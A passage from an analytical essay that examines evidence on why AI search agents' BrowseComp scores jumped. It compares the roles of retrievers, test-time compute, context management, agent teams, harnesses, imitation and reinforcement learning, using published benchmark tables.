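Competition mathematics and Epoch AI's combined measures are better evidence than BrowseComp that a jump happened, because they have earlier results to compare with. They place the change in 2024, with the first reasoning models. But RL for mathematics rewards a model for reasoning on its own, so the mathematics results can't show what happens when a model practises with tools over dozens of steps. BrowseComp tests this kind of tool use directly. Its first published scores are consistent with a real break in trend of a year or two in long web searches, on top of an acceleration that had already begun, but they can't be used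 to separate such a break from the effects of how the questions were filtered.

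## How much comes from search tools and from computation at answer time?

An agent's score depends on its search engine and how long it works, as well as how developers trained the model. Researchers can change the search engine and working time without retraining the model, so these rival explanations are the easiest to test. Much of the evidence comes from BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents.

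### How BrowseComp-Plus works

OpenAI published BrowseComp as questions and answers, without the pages that support them. To build BrowseComp-Plus, Chen and colleagues gave o3 each question with its answer and had it look for pages that supported every clue. The search failed for 124 questions, and for another 137 the team couldn't download all the pages. Fourteen student annotators spent more than 400 hours checking the other 1,005 questions and passed 830.

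The collection also needed distracting pages, so the team used GPT-4o to split each question into about seven simpler queries and added the pages that Google returned for them. The full collection has 100,195 documents, with about 76 distracting ones for each question.

Agents search it with a tool that returns the opening 512 tokens of the five best matches. Chen and colleagues can swap the retriever behind this tool and leave everything else alone. They tried several, including these two:

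- BM25 is a long-established method that looks for words the query and the document share, and gives rare words more weight.
- Qwen3-Embedding-8B is a neural network that turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and ranks documents by how closely their vectors match the query's. It can connect "former vet" with a page that says "gave up his animal practice", which BM25 would probably miss.

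The collection is easier for agents to search than the live web. Questions were kept only if o3 or an annotator could find evidence for them, which probably removed some of the most obscure ones. Many of the pages came from o3's searches, so the collection may also suit OpenAI's models slightly better than others. Chen and colleagues checked whether the collection's size mattered by adding about 9.7 million other documents. The ranking of retrievers and agents stayed much the same, but they tested only weak agents. One of these, Qwen3-32B, scored 10.36% with the stronger retriever before the documents were added and 7.11% after.

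### Changing the retriever and changing the model

| Model | Accuracy with BM25 | Accuracy with Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Searches per question with Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.90% | 70.12% | 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.28% | 63.49% | 24.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 28.67% | 42.89% | 18.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.34% | 36.75% | 9.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.54% | 36.14% | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.58% | 35.42% | 8.7 |
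| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.54% | 33.01% | 9.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.04% | 28.67% | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.49% | 10.36% | 0.9 |

The stronger retriever helped every model and more than doubled the accuracy of five of them. A better retriever alone can therefore produce a large gain, but o3 did better with the old keyword retriever than GPT-4.1 did with the modern one.

Replacing GPT-4.1 with o3 and BM25 with the stronger retriever adds 48.9 points in total, which happens to be almost as large as the gap between GPT-4o and deep research on BrowseComp. How much of the gain comes from each change depends on which is made first.

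| Order of the changes | Points from the retriever | Points from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever first, then model | 20.8 | 28.1 |
| Model first, then retriever | 14.2 | 34.7 |

The model accounts for 57% to 71% of the total, depending on which of the two improvements is counted first. Neither order is more correct, because either improvement alone is enough for some questions. OpenAI trained o3 to reason and use tools, but its underlying network may also differ from GPT-4.1's, so we can't attribute all of the model's share to RL.

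A model's search skill also affects how much a search engine finds. Using BM25, GPT-4.1 made about ten searches per question and found 16.4% of the evidence documents, while o3 made about 26 and found 56.6%. Each o3 search found more on average, so its queries were probably better as well as more numerous.

### How well do models answer without having to search?

In the oracle test, Chen and colleagues gave models all the evidence documents for each question. GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, answered 93.49% of the questions correctly. Annotators reviewed its failures and confirmed that the documents contained the information needed for the answers. Qwen3-32B scored 83.25%, and would have scored higher if the documents for 50 of the questions hadn't exceeded its input limit.

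Most of the difficulty is therefore in finding the evidence. The two models were 10 points apart in the oracle test but 25 points apart when they had to search with the stronger retriever, so Qwen3-32B's main weakness was searching rather than reading.

The oracle test makes the reasoning look easier than it is in a real search, because it removes the plausible wrong pages among which an agent has to recognise the right one. The result also doesn't show that the search engine was at fault. Given the whole question as the query, even the best retriever found only 77% of the evidence in its top 1,000 results, which are 1% of the collection. In these systems, the model still has to break the question into parts and decide what to look for next.

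How much a model gains from a better tool depends on whether it uses the tool. When Chen and colleagues let agents open whole documents instead of seeing only the first 512 tokens, GPT-4.1's score rose from 35.42% to 43.61%. Qwen3-32B opened about one document for every four questions and gained 1.3 points.

### More effort from the same network

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models have low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. The trained network is the same at every setting, so differences between them can't come from extra training. These are the results with the stronger retriever:

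| Model | Effort | Accuracy | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | Low | 13.37% | 1.9 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Medium | 29.88% | 13.6 |
| gpt-oss-20B | High | 34.58% | 23.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Low | 24.94% | 2.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Medium | 37.59% | 9.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B | High | 42.89% | 18.4 |

This is the cleanest evidence that test-time compute raises scores. The smaller model's accuracy went up more than two and a half times from low to high effort, but the returns diminished quickly. Going from low to medium added about 12 searches and 16.5 points, while medium to high added another 10 searches and only 4.7 points.

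The number of searches also leaves a lot unexplained. At high effort, gpt-oss-20B searched as often as o3 did but scored 29 points lower.

Simply letting a model do more is much less effective. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp with a search tool and a page reader on the live web, varying how many times it could use each.

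| Limit per tool | Searches made | Pages opened | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.9 | 0.6 | 10.3% |
| 30 | 13.8 | 1.3 | 10.5% |
| 100 | 14.2 | 1.4 | 12.6% |

Raising the limit from 30 to 100 added less than one search per question. The model stopped because it treated its answer as good enough or the search as stuck, with plenty of room left in its input limit.

Liu and colleagues added a line after each tool result showing the model how much of its allowance it had used and how much remained. With the limit at 100, accuracy rose from 12.6% to 14.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 improved by a similar amount. They also tried responding to each proposed answer with a message telling the agent to explore other sources first, which helped until the agent refused to search further. The effect of these prompts was only modest, and all the scores stayed far below deep research's 51.5%, even though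 Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model and had live web access and a generous limit.

### What does it mean to explain 80% of the variance?

The best-known figure in favour of test-time compute is the 80% of variance in BrowseComp performance that Anthropic attributed to token use in June 2025. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought this to 95%. The usual measure of variance explained is

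R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the score of run i, ŷᵢ is the score a fitted formula predicts for that run from the tokens used, and ȳ is the average score. R² is 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than guessing the average every time.

A high R² means that tokens predict scores well among the runs in the sample. It doesn't measure how much a model's score would change if it had more tokens, and it depends heavily on which runs are included. Suppose that doubling the tokens always adds 10 points and that using a better model always adds 15. A researcher runs both models at five budgets, each twice the previous one. The budgets contribute a variance of 200 and the models about 56, so tokens explain 78% of the total. If the researcher had run only the two smallest budgets, tokens would explain 31%, even though the effects of tokens and of the better model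 would be the same.

The invented example also shows how Anthropic's 80% fits with its other finding, that a newer model helped more than a doubled token budget. In the example, the better model helps more than doubling the budget, but tokens still explain most of the variance because the budgets vary widely.

A more serious problem is that the model itself determines how many tokens it uses. If we fit a straight line to the accuracy and search counts of the nine models tested with the stronger retriever in BrowseComp-Plus, the number of searches explains about 90% of the variance in accuracy. But Chen and colleagues gave every model the same tool and instructions and didn't fix the number of searches, so each model's own behavior determined when it stopped. Training that makes a model both more persistent and better at searching would produce the same correlation even if the extra searches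 themselves did little to improve accuracy.

Anthropic's post doesn't separate token use set by its engineers from token use determined by the models. It uses the 80% figure to argue for running several agents at once, which lets a system use more tokens on a question. The gpt-oss results support that use of the figure by showing that more computation can raise a fixed model's score, but they don't show that computation deserves 80% of the credit.

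### Clearing the record of a long search

An agent that does keep searching eventually fills its input limit. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open-weight model, puts the share of BrowseComp questions on which this happens at 20% or more, with a limit of 128,000 tokens. The DeepSeek team tried several remedies, which took effect once the record reached 80% of the limit:

- Summary: the model condenses the record and starts again from the summary.
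- Discard-75%: the software deletes the oldest three quarters of the tool calls.
- Discard-all: the software deletes every tool call and the agent starts again from the question.

Without any of these methods, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 51.4%. Summaries raised the score to 60.2%, with an average of 364 steps per question. Discard-all, the crudest method, raised it the most, to 67.6%.

Several other agents gained a similar amount. The table combines figures from *DeepSeek-V3.2*, *REDSearcher* and *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), which describes an agent for medical research.

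| Agent | Without context management | With context management | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| REDSearcher | 42.1% | 57.4% | 15.3 |
| QuarkMedSearch | 47.0% | 57.6% | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51.4% | 67.6% | 16.2 |
| GLM-4.7 | 52.0% | 66.6% | 14.6 |
| LongCat-Flash-Thinking | 56.6% | 73.1% | 16.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6% | 74.9% | 14.3 |

*QuarkMedSearch* offers an explanation for why deleting the whole record works so well. An agent that runs out of room has often chosen a poor plan early on and kept following it, and deleting the record frees it from that plan.

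A simple calculation supports this. Let s be the chance that an attempt ends with the right answer and u the chance that it runs out of room. If each restart is as good as a first attempt, and the agent can restart as often as it needs to, its final accuracy is

s + us + u²s + … = s / (1 − u)

For DeepSeek-V3.2, s is 51.4%. The formula gives the observed 67.6% when u is 24%, which is consistent with the share of 20% or more that DeepSeek reports. This suggests that discard-all works mainly by giving the agent another attempt. It isn't proof, because questions that fill the record are probably harder than average and the number of restarts is limited.

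*LoHoSearch* (2026) introduces a harder search test and questions how far these gains extend. Discarding the record and checking answers against the question's conditions added 14.03 points to DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on BrowseComp but only 6.8 on the new test, where it reached 16.82%. The paper describes the smaller gain as a limitation of current context management. However, going from about 10% to 16.82% raises the odds of a correct answer by about 80%, and the odds for most of the agents in the table rose by 80% to 110%. The proportional benefit may therefore be much the same, and the gain in points may look small only because the model rarely succeeds on the harder test.

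Context management adds roughly 15 points to the scores of agents that search for a long time, which is less than a third of the gap between GPT-4o and deep research. It would not help a model that stops after one or two searches, because its context window never fills up.

### Voting over many attempts

Another way to use more computation is to run an agent several times on the same question and choose among the answers. Majority voting picks the most common answer. Best-of-N picks the one with the highest score, which may be the agent's own confidence or another model's judgement. Pass@k counts a question as solved if any of the k answers is right, so it doesn't measure whether the system would have chosen the right one.

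Voting works when the right answer is the most common one, even if it appears in only a minority of attempts. Suppose a test has these three kinds of question:

| Share of questions | Chance of the right answer in one attempt | Most common wrong answer | Result of voting over many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 10% | Right |
| 25% | 30% | 5% | Right |
| 25% | 10% | 50% | Wrong |

A single attempt scores 40% on average, and voting over many attempts scores 75%. Pass@k, the share of questions answered correctly at least once in k attempts, would approach 100%, because even the hardest questions occasionally get a right answer. Voting falls short of that because it doesn't always select the right answer. Deep research scored 51.5% in one attempt but found the right answer at least once in 64 attempts for about 86% of the questions.

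DeepSeek also tried running several attempts and keeping the one with the fewest steps. This did about as well as discard-all but took many more steps in total. It works presumably because an agent on the right track finishes early, while one that has gone wrong tends to search aimlessly. A longer attempt at a given question may therefore be less likely to be correct than a short one, even though models that search longer do better overall.

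Voting can't account for deep research's 51.5%, which is a single-attempt score. Voting also wouldn't much help an agent like GPT-4o with browsing, which rarely reaches the right answer.

### Do teams of agents add anything beyond more tokens?

In Anthropic's system, a lead agent plans the work and starts several subagents, which search at the same time and report back. Each subagent has its own input limit, so the team can read far more than one agent. A team with Claude Opus 4 in the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents beat a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. In one task, the team found all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 by dividing up the list, while the single agent searched slowly and failed.

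That comparison didn't hold computation constant. Anthropic's agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its teams of agents use about 15 times as many. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) calculates that a team therefore uses about 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent, and attributes many of the gains from teams to this difference. Anthropic also says that teams work mainly because they help the system use enough tokens.

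When researchers try to equalise the computation, the advantage of using several agents on BrowseComp-like questions shrinks or disappears. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports tests of nine models on BrowseComp-Plus, alone and in four kinds of team, with the same total step limit. Coordinated teams did slightly better than a single agent, but teams whose members worked independently did 35% worse. A likely reason is that dividing a fixed number of steps among several agents leaves none of them with enough to follow a long chain of clues. But on a set of financial tasks, every kind of team beat the single agent by more than 50%, so the benefit of using a team depends a lot on how easily the work divides.

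*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that the study matched only average token budgets and described no hard limit for each attempt, and that centrally coordinated teams took 27.7 turns against 7.2 for the single agent. The average was about 4,800 tokens, very few for questions that can take dozens of searches. A study by Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela of Stanford held reasoning tokens constant on two other tests of multi-step questions. According to Tandemly, a single agent matched or beat all five team designs they tried.

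Teams of agents appear to be mostly a way to use more computation, and they are useful when one agent can't fit everything it needs to read in its context window.

### How much can the harness add?

The largest recent gains without retraining come from harnesses that control what a search returns. In *CORE*, Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran three models on BrowseComp-Plus in three harnesses, keeping the retriever, documents and grader the same. The Tongyi DeepResearch harness has another model summarise the pages the agent visits. The OpenResearcher harness lets the agent open pages and search their text.

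CORE, the team's own harness, returns short snippets instead. It retrieves 300 passages, reranks them with a more precise method and picks the most relevant snippet from each of the best ten. The agent can ask for more of the text around a snippet, and CORE leaves out snippets it has already shown.

| Model | Tongyi DeepResearch harness | OpenResearcher harness | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.70% | 91.45% | 94.94% |
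| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.71% | 80.72% | 87.11% |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B | 65.66% | 79.88% | 80.12% |

The choice of harness changed scores by 9 to 14 points. Tongyi's model did much better in CORE than in the harness its developers built for it. GPT-5.4 scored 94.94%, which is slightly higher than GPT-4.1's score in the oracle test and probably close to the maximum possible given the faulty questions.

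Vuong and colleagues also added CORE's parts to Tongyi's model one at a time:

| Setup | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No tools | 4.58% |
| Basic search | 62.61% |
| Search that returns selected snippets | 70.84% |
| Snippets and context management | 80.12% |

Basic search alone added 58 points to the score of Tongyi's model, and the better harness added another 17.5. By comparison, browsing added 1.3 points to GPT-4o's score on BrowseComp. The two tests are not equally hard, but that can't explain much of the gap between 58 points and 1.3. Tongyi's developers had trained their model for long searches, whereas OpenAI had trained GPT-4o as a chat model.

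The harness makes a bigger difference when the evidence is harder to find. Vuong and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 on 232 questions about a collection of 6 million Wikipedia articles. It scored 30.17% in the Tongyi DeepResearch harness and 51.29% in CORE, a difference of 21 points. On a collection of 553 million web documents, the difference was 17.5 points, though that test had only 57 questions.

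### Is using a large budget itself a learned skill?

Someone who credits training for the 2025 jump can accept all these results and still argue that a model has to learn to use a large search budget well. The clearest example is Qwen3-32B, which averaged fewer than one search per question despite instructions to search, so neither a higher limit nor context management would have helped it. Gemini 2.5 Pro searched more but also left most of its budget unused.

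The gpt-oss models seem to contradict this, since the same network makes 2 searches at one effort setting and 24 at another, but they presumably respond to the setting because their developers trained them to. At low effort, gpt-oss-20B scored only 3 points more than Qwen3-32B.

Comparing harnesses gives better evidence that an agent's persistence doesn't come from training alone. In the Tongyi DeepResearch harness, GPT-5.4 made 4.5 searches per question, and each returned about 26,000 tokens. In CORE, the same model, without retraining, made 16.8 searches per question, almost four times as many, and each returned about 3,400 tokens. An agent's persistence therefore depends partly on how much text the software gives it.

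We can roughly estimate how much better tools could have helped a chat model in early 2025. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash were all tested on both the live BrowseComp, in Liu and colleagues' simple setup, and BrowseComp-Plus with the stronger retriever. Their live scores were between 29% and 44% of their BrowseComp-Plus scores. If the same ratio held for GPT-4.1, its 35.42% on BrowseComp-Plus would correspond to about 10–16% on the live web. That is well above GPT-4o's 1.9% but far below Deep Research's 51.5%, so part of the published gap could come from search tools and improvements in chat models. A more elaborate workflow might have closed more of the gap, as BrowseMaster's did for DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek-R1 was already a reasoning model.

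Most models of 2025 therefore couldn't have matched deep research just by having more time or a better search engine, so the reply is largely right about them. But the reply is an argument for training in general, not for RL in particular. A model can also learn persistence by imitating long searches, and RL doesn't always produce it. Search-R1, a Qwen model trained with RL to use a search engine, made 1.7 searches per question and scored 10.36%, the same as Qwen3-32B.

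## What do experiments on a fixed base model show?

OpenAI compared GPT-4o with deep research, but the two differ in several ways. Other research groups have come closer to a controlled experiment by training one open model in stages and testing it after each stage. The size of the network stays the same, so it can't explain the gains. It is harder to tell how much of the gains came from imitation and how much from RL, because the two methods overlap.

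### Reasoning models with a browser but no practice in using it

We are missing a score for o3 with a browser but before its browsing training. The nearest substitute is the 9.5% that DeepSeek-R1 scored in the search loop used by Li and colleagues. They also tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini on two sets of training questions.

| Questions | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| WebDancer's training set | 84.4% | 90.2% |
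| WebSailor's training set | 38.9% | 47.3% |
| BrowseComp | 9.5% | 26.3% |

DeepSeek-R1 could use a search tool, since it did well on WebDancer's questions, but most of those need very few tool calls, and it did badly on questions that need many. The middle row probably understates both models' performance, because some of those questions have more than one valid answer. o4-mini is a less useful baseline because OpenAI had trained it, like o3, to use tools.

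Smaller models gained even less from a browser. Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 0.5% without tools and 2.8% in a search workflow called Search-o1. Qwen2.5-32B, a chat model of the same size, scored 0.6% without tools and 0.1% with Search-o1.

The simple search loop doesn't explain these low scores. Liu and colleagues ran o3 in WebExplorer's harness, which has only a search tool and a page reader, and it scored 50.9%, about the same as in OpenAI's own test. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 12.2% in the same harness. Li and colleagues used a similar loop for DeepSeek-R1, though with a different model to summarise pages. Most of the 41-point gap between o3 and DeepSeek-R1 therefore comes from the models. Tool training is an obvious possible cause, but the two models also have different base models.

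A model that hasn't been trained to search may do badly partly because the format is unfamiliar. In *SFR-DeepResearch*, Nguyen, Pandit and colleagues (2025) gave two reasoning models search tools and tested them on FRAMES, a set of questions that require facts from several pages. In the standard chat format, the models' thinking got worse after the first turn, and they gave up early or repeated themselves. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the models had been trained mainly on single-step tasks.

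Nguyen and colleagues' new harness therefore makes every step look like the first by putting the question and all earlier tool calls and results into one message, without the model's old thoughts. It also lets the model condense its notes, and returns an explanation of any faulty tool call so the model can correct it. They then applied RL directly, without an imitation stage.

| Model | Standard format | New harness | New harness and RL |
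|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52.5% | 58.8% | 63.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 58.0% | 68.0% | 72.0% |

For both models, the harness added more than RL did. FRAMES is much easier than BrowseComp, so the proportions may differ there, but BrowseMaster's score of more than 30% with DeepSeek-R1 is consistent with this result. Without browsing training, DeepSeek-R1 scores between 10% and a little over 30% on BrowseComp, depending on the harness. If o3 would have scored in that range before its browsing training, the training added roughly 20 to 40 points to deep research's score. This estimate is rough because o3 may have been a better reasoner than DeepSeek-R1 from the start.

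### REDSearcher, stage by stage

*REDSearcher* gives the most detailed account of what each training stage adds. Its text agent starts from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a network with 30 billion parameters that uses about 3 billion of them for each token. The paper compares versions with different amounts of mid-training, which covers grounding (picking relevant facts out of noisy pages), planning, and tool use. The tool-use part includes simulated tool calls and records of long searches through a stored copy of the web.

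Every version then went through the imitation stage. The table gives scores after imitation on BrowseComp and on its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-ZH.

| Mid-training before imitation | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.74% | 26.82% |
| Grounding | 36.61% | 27.34% |
| Grounding and planning | 36.97% | 29.84% |
| Grounding, planning and tool use | 40.44% | 38.75% |

With imitation alone, the agent scored almost 35%. Mid-training added 5.7 points, and more than half of that gain came from the tool-use part. That part also uses recorded behaviour, so it resembles a larger and cheaper round of imitation.

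After RL, the BrowseComp score rose from 39.4% to 42.1%, a gain of 2.7 points. The 39.4% and the 40.44% in the table seem to describe the same model, since both are reported with the same four-test average of 47.4%. If the higher figure is the correct baseline, the gain was only 1.7 points. A single run on the full set has a margin of error of about ±2.7 points at these scores, so BrowseComp alone is weak evidence that RL helped this agent.

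The evidence for RL is stronger on the other tests. The average over all four tests rose by 3.9 points, and most of the increase seems to come from BrowseComp-ZH, where the agent scored 49.8% after RL, 11 points above the score in the last row of the table. So RL probably did improve this agent, but by very different amounts on two tests of the same kind.

*REDSearcher* gives no score for the text model before training, but it does for the model behind its image-handling version. That model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Thinking, scored 0.2% on BrowseComp with the same set of tools. Imitation raised the score to 30.1%, and RL then raised it to 31.2%, so imitation accounts for about 96% of the total gain.

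However, the 0.2% score is suspiciously low. The image-handling version learned from recorded searches by a larger model in the same family, which itself scored only 0.3% on BrowseComp. A model can outperform the one it learned from by copying only its successful searches, but a hundredfold improvement is hard to explain that way. Perhaps the untrained models hardly used their tools on questions without pictures, or perhaps the image-handling version also learned from text searches. The pattern is less extreme on MM-BrowseComp, a similar test with images, where the untrained model scored 10.7%, the version after imitation 25.3% and the version after RL 23.5%.

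The text agent's gains seem to come from better searching. Without tools, it scored lowest of the systems *REDSearcher* compared, so it had not simply memorised more facts than the others.

### Does RL add more in other agents?

In WebExplorer, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and found that RL roughly doubled its BrowseComp score, from 7.9% after imitation to 15.7%. Both scores are averages of four runs. In WebSailor, Li and colleagues also report clear improvements from RL, with the largest on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH. After imitation and RL, the 32-billion-parameter WebSailor scored 10.5% on BrowseComp, while the chat model it started from had scored 0.1% in the Search-o1 workflow. Tongyi DeepResearch is the same size as REDSearcher's agent and has a similar final score of 43.4%, but a final score doesn't show what each stage contributed.

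Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) report a fuller set of measurements in *CAFE*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to trigger a critique when a search seems to be going wrong. The same model then acts as critic, writes a short comment and resumes the search. For the imitation stage, they collected the untrained model's failed searches. A stronger model, Kimi-K2.5, found the first serious mistake in each one, criticised it and continued the search to a correct answer.

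On BrowseComp-Plus, the untrained model scored 4.4%. Imitation raised this to 5.3%, ordinary RL to 6.8%, and the full method, with extra training for the critic, to 7.7%. The scores are low partly because only exact matches with the reference answer counted. The differences are also small. On a test of 830 questions, imitation would have added about seven correct answers, and ordinary RL about twelve more.

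The next table compares the stages for the agents with separate scores. "At most" marks gains from imitation that may be smaller because the untrained model has no score. The last column gives the factor by which RL multiplied the odds of a correct answer.

| Agent and test | Imitation | Mid-training | RL | Odds after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REDSearcher, BrowseComp | At most 34.7 points | 5.7 points | 2.7 points | × 1.12 |
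| REDSearcher with images, BrowseComp | 29.9 points | Not reported | 1.1 points | × 1.05 |
| WebExplorer, BrowseComp | At most 7.9 points | None | 7.8 points | × 2.17 |
| CAFE with ordinary RL, BrowseComp-Plus | 0.9 points | None | 1.5 points | × 1.30 |

RL added least where imitation had already produced a persistent agent. REDSearcher's text agent made about 100 tool calls per question when RL began, while WebExplorer's made about 11 and still had a lot to gain by searching longer. This suggests that imitation and RL can partly replace each other, but the agents differ in many other ways, and four rows are too few to establish a rule.

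*CAFE* offers a better test of this idea, because Liu and colleagues applied the same procedure to two models. These are average scores on seven easier question-answering tests:

| Starting model | Untrained | After imitation | After ordinary RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11.0% | 34.8% | 47.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.1% | 40.8% | 49.7% |

Imitation provided about two thirds of the smaller model's gain but less than a quarter of the larger one's. The smaller model could barely do the task at first, so it had much more to learn from examples. The share of the gain due to RL therefore depends on the starting model and the set of examples.

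The amount of RL also matters. Li and colleagues stopped after 50 training steps because each step was so slow, and the main RL run for *CAFE* took about two days on eight processors. OpenAI could run far more RL than that, and a small gain from a short run is poor evidence about what a long one would do. The DR Tulu 2 team reached 44.6% with RL alone, which shows that RL can do much more than add a few points at the end of training.

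### Why RL on short questions did not teach persistence

Search-R1 was trained with plenty of RL, but on easy questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, two older collections of questions about facts in Wikipedia. Li and colleagues note that an agent can usually answer questions like HotpotQA's in one or two rounds of searching. Stopping after two searches therefore barely lowers the agent's reward, so the reward doesn't encourage it to keep searching.

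Chen and colleagues tested the 32-billion-parameter Search-R1 on BrowseComp-Plus, where it behaved much as it had in training. The table compares it with Qwen3-32B, which had no similar search training.

| | Search-R1 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Searches per question, stronger retriever | 1.69 | 0.94 |
| Evidence documents found, stronger retriever | 10.2% | 7.8% |
| Accuracy, stronger retriever | 10.36% | 10.36% |
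| Accuracy, keyword retriever | 3.86% | 3.49% |

Search-R1 searched more than Qwen3-32B and found slightly more of the evidence, but its accuracy was almost the same. The comparison isn't a true before-and-after test, because Chen and colleagues say only that Search-R1 is built on a Qwen model, which may be older than Qwen3-32B. If so, RL may have improved a weaker model until it matched a stronger one. Either way, Search-R1 hadn't learned to carry out a long search.

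Several agents all built on the same model, QwQ-32B, show the same thing. QwQ-32B scored 2.8% on BrowseComp in the Search-o1 workflow without further training.

| Agent trained from QwQ-32B | BrowseComp |
|---|---|
| WebThinker | 2.8% |
| WebDancer | 3.8% |
| ASearcher | 5.2% |

The training did help on GAIA, where WebThinker scored 48.5%, compared with 39.8% for QwQ-32B in Search-o1. But the agents were trained on questions that needed relatively few steps. Liu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 answer the training questions for several agents. It averaged 5.4 turns on WebDancer's questions and 6.5 on ASearcher's, compared with 9.9 on WebExplorer's.

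Harder practice questions were probably the most important change from WebDancer to WebSailor. Another version of WebDancer, which appears to start from the same chat model as WebSailor-32B, scored 2.5%, while WebSailor-32B scored 10.5%. Li and colleagues credit their new questions and recorded searches along with their RL method.

*CAFE* shows that the gain from RL can be much smaller when the questions are longer. Ordinary RL raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 63.1% to 80.6% on 2WikiMultihopQA, a test that matches the model's training questions, but added only 1.5 points on BrowseComp-Plus.

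RL can also produce long searches that achieve nothing. In one of the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, an agent's tool calls rose quickly during RL while its reward and test scores fell, because it had begun to repeat identical calls. Long attempts contain more steps and so had more influence on each update, even when they failed. The team fixed this by dividing the advantage of each attempt by its number of steps, T:

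A = (r − r̄) / (σ × T)

With this change, the number of tool calls rose more slowly and the scores improved. The starting model still mattered more for persistence than RL did. The version built on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b made up to ten times as many tool calls as the versions built on QwQ-32B and Qwen3-8B, and it already made more before RL began.

These results show that a developer's use of agentic RL is not enough to predict a high BrowseComp score. The practice tasks must also be long enough that the model usually gets no reward if it gives up early, and the model must sometimes solve them. OpenAI's browsing datasets for deep research may have been the first to meet both conditions.

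### How much of the imitation is really RL?

A defender of RL can reply that gains attributed to imitation in the stage-by-stage figures came originally from RL, because the teacher models that produced the recorded searches had themselves been trained with it. Li and colleagues used reasoning models such as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 as teachers, *CAFE* used Kimi-K2.5, and Liu and colleagues used an unnamed commercial model.

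The reply is right about how credit is counted. The 2.7 points in *REDSearcher* measure what one more round of RL added to an agent that had already learned from examples. RL's total contribution, including whatever it gave the teachers, could be many times larger. The order of the training stages matters for the same reason as the order of changes to the model and retriever in BrowseComp-Plus, because whichever comes second gets credit only for gains the first didn't already produce.

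The reply is a weaker defence of agentic RL in particular. DeepSeek trained R1 by RL mainly to reason, and R1 scored only 9.5% as a search agent. In the same loop, WebSailor-32B scored 10.5% and the 72-billion-parameter version scored 12.0%, so students trained on examples from teachers of this kind ended up slightly ahead of R1. Reasoning RL and a filter for successful searches were apparently enough to supply those examples, and the students' own agentic RL came afterwards. But these scores are far below deep research's 51.5%, so they can't show that the same method would reach that level.

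The filter itself blurs the line between the two methods. With K attempts and rewards r_k of 1 or 0, as in GRPO, the simplest RL update moves the network's parameters θ in this direction:

g = (1/K) Σ_k r_k ∇_θ log π_θ(τ_k)

Here π_θ(τ_k) is the probability that the model produces trajectory τ_k, counting only the parts it writes itself, and ∇_θ log π_θ(τ_k) is the change in the parameters that raises the log of this probability fastest. Failed attempts have a reward of zero, so they drop out of the sum. The remaining terms make the successful attempts more likely, which is exactly what supervised fine-tuning on those attempts does. Fine-tuning a model on its own correct attempts is therefore a basic form of RL.

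GRPO still differs in practice because it also makes failed attempts less likely and keeps collecting new attempts as the model changes. Copying a teacher, however, can show the student a strategy it would never have tried, which is presumably why examples helped the weakest models most.

How much RL contributed therefore depends on how broadly we define it. It accounts for nearly all the gains in this section if it includes any training that selects attempts by their reward, since all these teams kept only recorded searches with correct answers, but often for just a few points if it means only the final stage, in which the student learns from its own attempts. People who credit RL with the 2025 jump usually mean something closer to the narrower definition. A useful experiment would train two copies of one model on recorded searches from two equally accurate teachers, only one of which had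 been through agentic RL.

An agent can score fairly well on BrowseComp through imitation alone. Before its RL stage, the *REDSearcher* text agent had learned only from existing text and recorded behaviour, and it scored about 40%. *REDSearcher* lists 37.8% for Gemini 3 Pro and 49.7% for o3. By 2026, a fairly small model could get most of the way to deep research's score without any agentic RL of its own.

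OpenAI may not have been able to do the same in early 2025. Imitation requires examples, and there was probably no agent then that could supply thousands of successful long searches. OpenAI could have recorded people or filtered the rare successes of its own reasoning models, and it may have done either. The later experiments show that imitation can pass on search skill with few resources, but they are much less informative about how a developer creates that skill in the first strong agent. RL is the most plausible way.

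### Does RL add new ability or make existing ability more reliable?

Some researchers suspect that RL teaches a model little that is new. On this view, the model could already find the right answer occasionally, and RL only makes it do so more often. Comparing pass@1 with pass@k is the usual way to investigate. If a model solves question i with probability p_i in one attempt, then

pass@k = average over questions of [1 − (1 − p_i)^k]

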